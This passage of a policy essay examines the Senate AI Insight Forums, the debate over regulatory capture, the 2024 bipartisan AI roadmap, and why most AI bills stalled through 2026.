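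Nobody published how long each person spoke. The loose format that helped Ton-That could also help critics of industry. At the ninth forum, for example, Matthew Biggs, president of a union for engineers and technical workers, spoke at length. When technology executives urged the government to make "big bets" on AI, he answered that spending billions of taxpayers' dollars required strict oversight.

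But Schumer had steered that discussion from the start. He mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then asked Schmidt the first few questions, which were about developing AI to keep America's military advantage. Miller reported that the dangers of spending more on military AI got little attention. Giving Biggs more time to speak would have helped, and so would a different opening question.

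### Why a guest list cannot prove capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the first forum to asking beer distributors how to solve alcohol problems. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, said he was not surprised that big companies favored regulation, "because they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators."

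Rubio argues that a strict rule can protect the large companies it was supposed to restrain. If every developer needed a license that required expensive tests and a team of lawyers, a large company could spread the cost over many customers, while a start-up might never launch its product.

That is a real risk of licensing, but a large company's support for a rule does not show that the rule exists for the company's benefit. Microsoft wanted licenses, while IBM opposed them. Hawley, Warren and Graham had all attacked the forum, yet Hawley wanted licenses and the other two had introduced a bill that included them. Malo Bourgon wanted them because he feared human extinction. If Congress had passed a licensing law, nobody could have told from the guest list who had persuaded it, or whether the law's safety benefits outweighed the loss of competition.

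The executives also wanted different things. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, observed that their advice mostly matched their companies' interests. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, praised open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, two months after Meta released such a model. Rules that suited Meta could have hurt a company that kept its models private.

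People also use "capture" for the opposite result, when companies persuade lawmakers to pass weak rules or none. If both strict licenses and the absence of licenses count as proof, no outcome could disprove the charge. A proper test would have to show that companies sought a particular rule or exemption, that lawmakers agreed because of them, and that the public lost as a result. Attendance at the forums shows only that companies had a chance to make their case. A balanced guest list would not rule out capture either, since companies can also lobby in private meetings like the one between Smith and Blumenthal.

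The secrecy made both the accusation and the defense harder to check. With transcripts, outsiders could have traced a company's request through the discussion and into the working group's later recommendations. The written statements show what speakers asked for but not how the senators responded.

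## What came of the forums, and why was no comprehensive law passed?

The forums led to a 31-page roadmap, which the working group published on May 15, 2024. It made recommendations to Senate committees but included no bill. The committees approved several AI bills that summer, but Congress ended the year without passing the main ones. This was mainly because the roadmap came out less than six months before an election, and because Senate procedure let a few Republicans stop bills that had support in both parties.

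### What the roadmap asked for

The clearest request in the roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, was for money. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. Jalonick (2024) wrote in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* that the senators wanted $32 billion over three years, while Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024) correctly gave it as an annual sum.

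The $32 billion goal came from a national commission, which estimated that federal agencies had spent about $1 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2020 and wanted Congress to double that every year for five years (Ambrose, 2024, *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*). By fiscal 2023, actual spending was only about $3 billion. Spending caps ruled out a big increase in the ordinary budget, so the senators asked for emergency funding. Schumer expected defense to need about as much again. According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the government invested roughly $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, about a tenth of the goal.

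The senators also supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law". They wanted it to limit how much personal data companies collect, require them to keep it secure, give consumers rights over it, and deal with data brokers, the firms that trade in it. Such a law would have affected AI companies but covered only one part of what Schumer had described in June 2023.

On rules for AI itself, the senators mostly asked committees to think about whether rules were needed. Three of Schumer's earlier ideas became much weaker:

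- In June 2023 he had said that Congress needed to require explanations of AI systems' answers. The roadmap asked committees "to explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".
- In April 2023 he had proposed mandatory independent testing before release. The roadmap asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring tests. In the meantime it encouraged companies not to release systems that fell short of "industry standards".
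- He had promised accountability for harm by businesses. The roadmap asked committees to "consider whether there is a need for additional standards" on liability.

The senators also asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

They were firmer about some harms, asking for legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and writing that consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI. They added that an opaque system might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. This position could matter a great deal to a bank or an employer, but it relied on laws Congress had already passed.

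The wording was cautious because the working group could not write bills on the committees' behalf, and two Republicans and two Democrats had to agree on every line. But the senators had spent almost a year preparing the document, and it gave the committees little help in resolving most of the disputes from the forums.

Schumer had told a conference earlier that month, "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan" (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Committees would instead turn the roadmap into separate bills. The lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) concluded in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* that the senators did not "even contemplate a comprehensive AI law". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the group's members now hoped for several "base hits" that year, meaning laws on single issues.

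### The shadow report

Technology companies liked the roadmap, but many civil society groups did not. Victoria Espinel, who heads a software trade group, praised its focus on innovation, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had spoken at the first forum, said the senators had "missed an opportunity to present real ideas". Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher who had also spoken there, was less surprised and called the roadmap "a guidance document" written for senators who mostly faced reelection.

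The longest reply came on May 20, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" (EPIC, 2024). *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024) does not analyze the roadmap in depth, because its contributors thought it "futile to engage with the product" of a process that served corporate interests. Instead, it lists 206 resources on AI's harms and how to address them, under eleven headings including labor, immigration, competition and climate change. The contributors wanted enforceable laws that would, for example, limit the personal data companies could gather and require developers to show that their systems worked as advertised.

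Their main argument was that Congress had enough evidence before the first forum began. This is convincing for subjects such as biased hiring software and workplace surveillance, which researchers had studied for years, but less so for the risks from AGI, on which the speakers at the eighth forum disagreed. Better evidence also might not have won the Republican votes that any bill needed.

### How far the bills got

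Schumer said in May that bills on AI in elections were among the Senate's "highest priorities" for the year. The Rules Committee, chaired by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, approved three of them on the day the roadmap came out. On July 31, the Commerce and Homeland Security committees approved more AI bills. The table shows what happened to some of the main proposals.

| Bill | Purpose | Outcome |
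|---|---|---|
| S. 3050, the working group's own bill | Included a study of gaps in financial regulation of AI | Did not become law as a separate act |
| Three election bills | Ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates, require labels on political ads made with AI, and create voluntary guidelines for election offices | Approved in committee; two blocked on the Senate floor; none became law |
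| Future of AI Innovation Act | Authorize the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing AI | Approved in committee; did not become law |
| VET AI Act | Support independent audits of AI systems | Approved in committee; did not become law |
| DEFIANCE Act | Let victims of fake sexual images sue | Passed the Senate in July 2024, but not the House that year |
| Take It Down Act | Criminalize publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and make platforms remove them | Became law in May 2025 |

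The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects. Klobuchar tried the same shortcut a week later with two of her election bills, but a Republican objected. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*, Schumer regretted the objection but counted at least five AI bills that had made some progress in two weeks.

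The Commerce Committee's bills met opposition from Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican. During a markup, he proposed replacing the text of the Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's executive order on AI and similar policies. Axios (2024) reported that no other senator supported him. But Cruz and a few other Republicans later objected when lawmakers tried to attach the committee's bills to legislation that Congress had to pass before the end of the year.

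That was the last chance for most of them. Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had both indicated that they would try to add AI measures to a spending deal or the annual defense bill. But the talks had reportedly collapsed by the first week of December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*.

Cruz then helped pass the Take It Down Act, the only bill in the table that became law. He and Klobuchar sponsored it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law deals with a harm that almost nobody defends. It created no AI regulator and put no general duties on companies that develop AI models. In December 2025 Congress also added some AI provisions to the annual defense law. Tech Policy Press described that law's AI guardrails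 as "very limited". One requires intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their own AI models are.

### Did Republicans walk away?

Schumer gave his explanation in a Senate speech on December 10, 2024. He said that after the November elections, "Senate Republicans chose to walk away from the bipartisan negotiations", according to the Congressional Record. He also thanked Young and Rounds for their work and blamed only a "handful" of Republicans for standing in the way.

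Republicans had just won the presidency and the Senate when the talks ended, so opponents of the bills only had to wait a few weeks for the party to take control. Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, saw the bills as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation.

The bills were still pending in November, nearly 17 months after Schumer's speech at CSIS. The forums and the roadmap had taken almost 11 of those months. The committees approved most of their bills in late July, shortly before the summer recess and the final months of the election campaign. If the bills had been ready a year earlier, Republicans would have had less reason to hold out for a new president, though some might have objected anyway.

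Schumer also controlled the Senate's schedule. In August 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) and twelve other organizations wrote to him that good technology bills had too often died under his leadership because they never got a public vote. They cited two antitrust bills from 2022, which the Judiciary Committee had approved 20–2 and 16–6, and a bill to stop the police from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. Schumer had said he lacked the votes for the antitrust bills, but senators from both parties told him he was wrong.

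None of those was an AI bill, but the complaint applies to the election bills too. Schumer had called them a top priority, yet Klobuchar had to rely on a procedure that a single senator could block. Schumer could have scheduled votes on them, though each might have taken several days and he would still have needed Republican votes. A failed vote would at least have put every senator's position on record before the election the bills were meant to protect. By December he was using the remaining time to confirm Biden's nominees, a sensible choice for a leader about to lose his majority.

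The House was another obstacle, though a largely untested one. KUNC (2023) reported that Kevin McCarthy, then the speaker, opposed a new agency for AI. His successor, Johnson, said "We want to resist overregulating" (quoted in The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI*, 2024). A strict licensing law would probably have failed in the House, but the Senate never sent it one, and Schumer said he and Johnson had agreed to try to finish some AI legislation in 2024. The best evidence of House resistance is the DEFIANCE Act, which the House did not pass that year even though no senator had objected to it.

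### Was AI changing too fast?

The working group wrote in the roadmap that AI's rapid evolution made it hard to assign legal liability. It also wanted any system of risk rules to allow regular updates. A law that covered only models above a certain size, for example, could miss smaller ones that later became just as capable.

AI's rapid development did not stop the European Parliament from giving final approval to the AI Act in March 2024. The act included provisions for systems like ChatGPT, which had spread while the law was being negotiated. Congress could likewise have set broad duties and let an agency update the technical details. Some of the stalled bills hardly depended on technical progress. A ban on faking a candidate's words, for example, would still make sense as the software changed. Schumer himself had cited AI's speed as a reason to act within months.

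### What industry wanted

The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets cited in Roll Call. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023 on all issues, not only AI, according to calculations in the shadow report. Accountable Tech (2024), an advocacy group, called the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" that had helped delay legislation.

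The record of the bills only partly supports this. Industry backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which failed. On November 21, 2024, a group letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), urged congressional leaders to take "swift and decisive action" on AI before the session ended, but they did not. Companies also welcomed the $32 billion a year, which never came. If industry had been in control, it should at least have got the bills and the money it wanted.

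Industry pressure better explains what the bills left out. None of the bills in the table would have required developers to get a license or pass a safety test before releasing a model. Companies may have persuaded senators to leave such rules out, but Rounds and Young had their own reasons to avoid them, and Schumer had made innovation his top priority before the forums began.

### Would open meetings have helped?

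On November 30, 2026, the day before Senate Democrats chose their next leader, Hickok and Rotenberg argued that the closed forums had contributed to the failure to pass a comprehensive law. Without public hearings, they wrote, the press and the public didn't understand the proposals well or see why Congress needed to act, so voters put less pressure on senators.

Blumenthal and Hawley, however, published their licensing plan and questioned witnesses about it in public hearings, and Congress did not pass that either. The shadow report cited a poll in which 56 percent of Americans favored regulation, but few people were likely to vote on the issue. Chowdhury pointed out in 2024 that voters were mainly worried about inflation and the economy.

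Public attention to AI has since grown. Hickok and Rotenberg cited a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. In exit polls from the November 2026 elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Holding the forums behind closed doors was at most a small reason that no comprehensive law passed. Televising them might have drawn some of this attention sooner, but concerns about jobs, children's safety and data centers near people's homes probably did more to create it than any Senate meeting could.

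### The vote on state laws

Schumer lost the majority in January 2025. Later that month, after the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a powerful new model, he said AI would remain a top priority for him, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But Republicans now set the agenda, and the next major dispute was over whether states could regulate AI while Congress did not.

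House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which could pass the Senate without 60 votes. Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she abandoned it and joined Democrats and Susan Collins of Maine in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

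Demand Progress took the result as proof that large technology companies tend to lose when senators have to vote in public. The margin exaggerates how united the Senate was. At least four Republicans had already publicly opposed the moratorium, leaving at most 49 of the party's 53 senators to support it. Once it was sure to fail, the others had little reason to vote for it. Many opponents also wanted to protect the states' powers and had no particular federal rules in mind. Cheddar reported that some conservatives who opposed the moratorium thought a federal standard could help, while others thought the states were best placed to protect people until Congress acted.

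The vote does support a narrower version of Hickok and Rotenberg's argument. The moratorium was a specific, published clause with a date for a vote, so governors, state legislators and campaigners knew exactly what to oppose. Schumer's forums and roadmap never gave supporters of regulation anything as definite to campaign for.

Republicans had trouble with a large AI bill of their own. Blackburn drafted a broad framework, and Cruz at first doubted that such an omnibus could get through the Senate, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He later reportedly decided to support it, but Congress has not passed it.

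### Schumer's return

By the fall of 2026, senators were again discussing how to organize their work on AI. Schumer asked for a classified briefing in September, and John Hickenlooper, the Colorado Democrat behind the VET AI Act, proposed a select committee. Like the forums, it could work across the existing committees' boundaries. But unless the Senate let it send bills to the floor, it would have to hand its findings to the same committees that received the roadmap.

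In the November elections Democrats won nine Republican Senate seats, giving them a majority with 56. On December 1 they re-elected Schumer as their leader, reportedly by 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whom many progressives supported. Schumer said voters wanted "an agenda of economic populism", according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’*. An AI bill could fit that agenda if it dealt with jobs or the cost of powering data centers. It would still need some Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto it.
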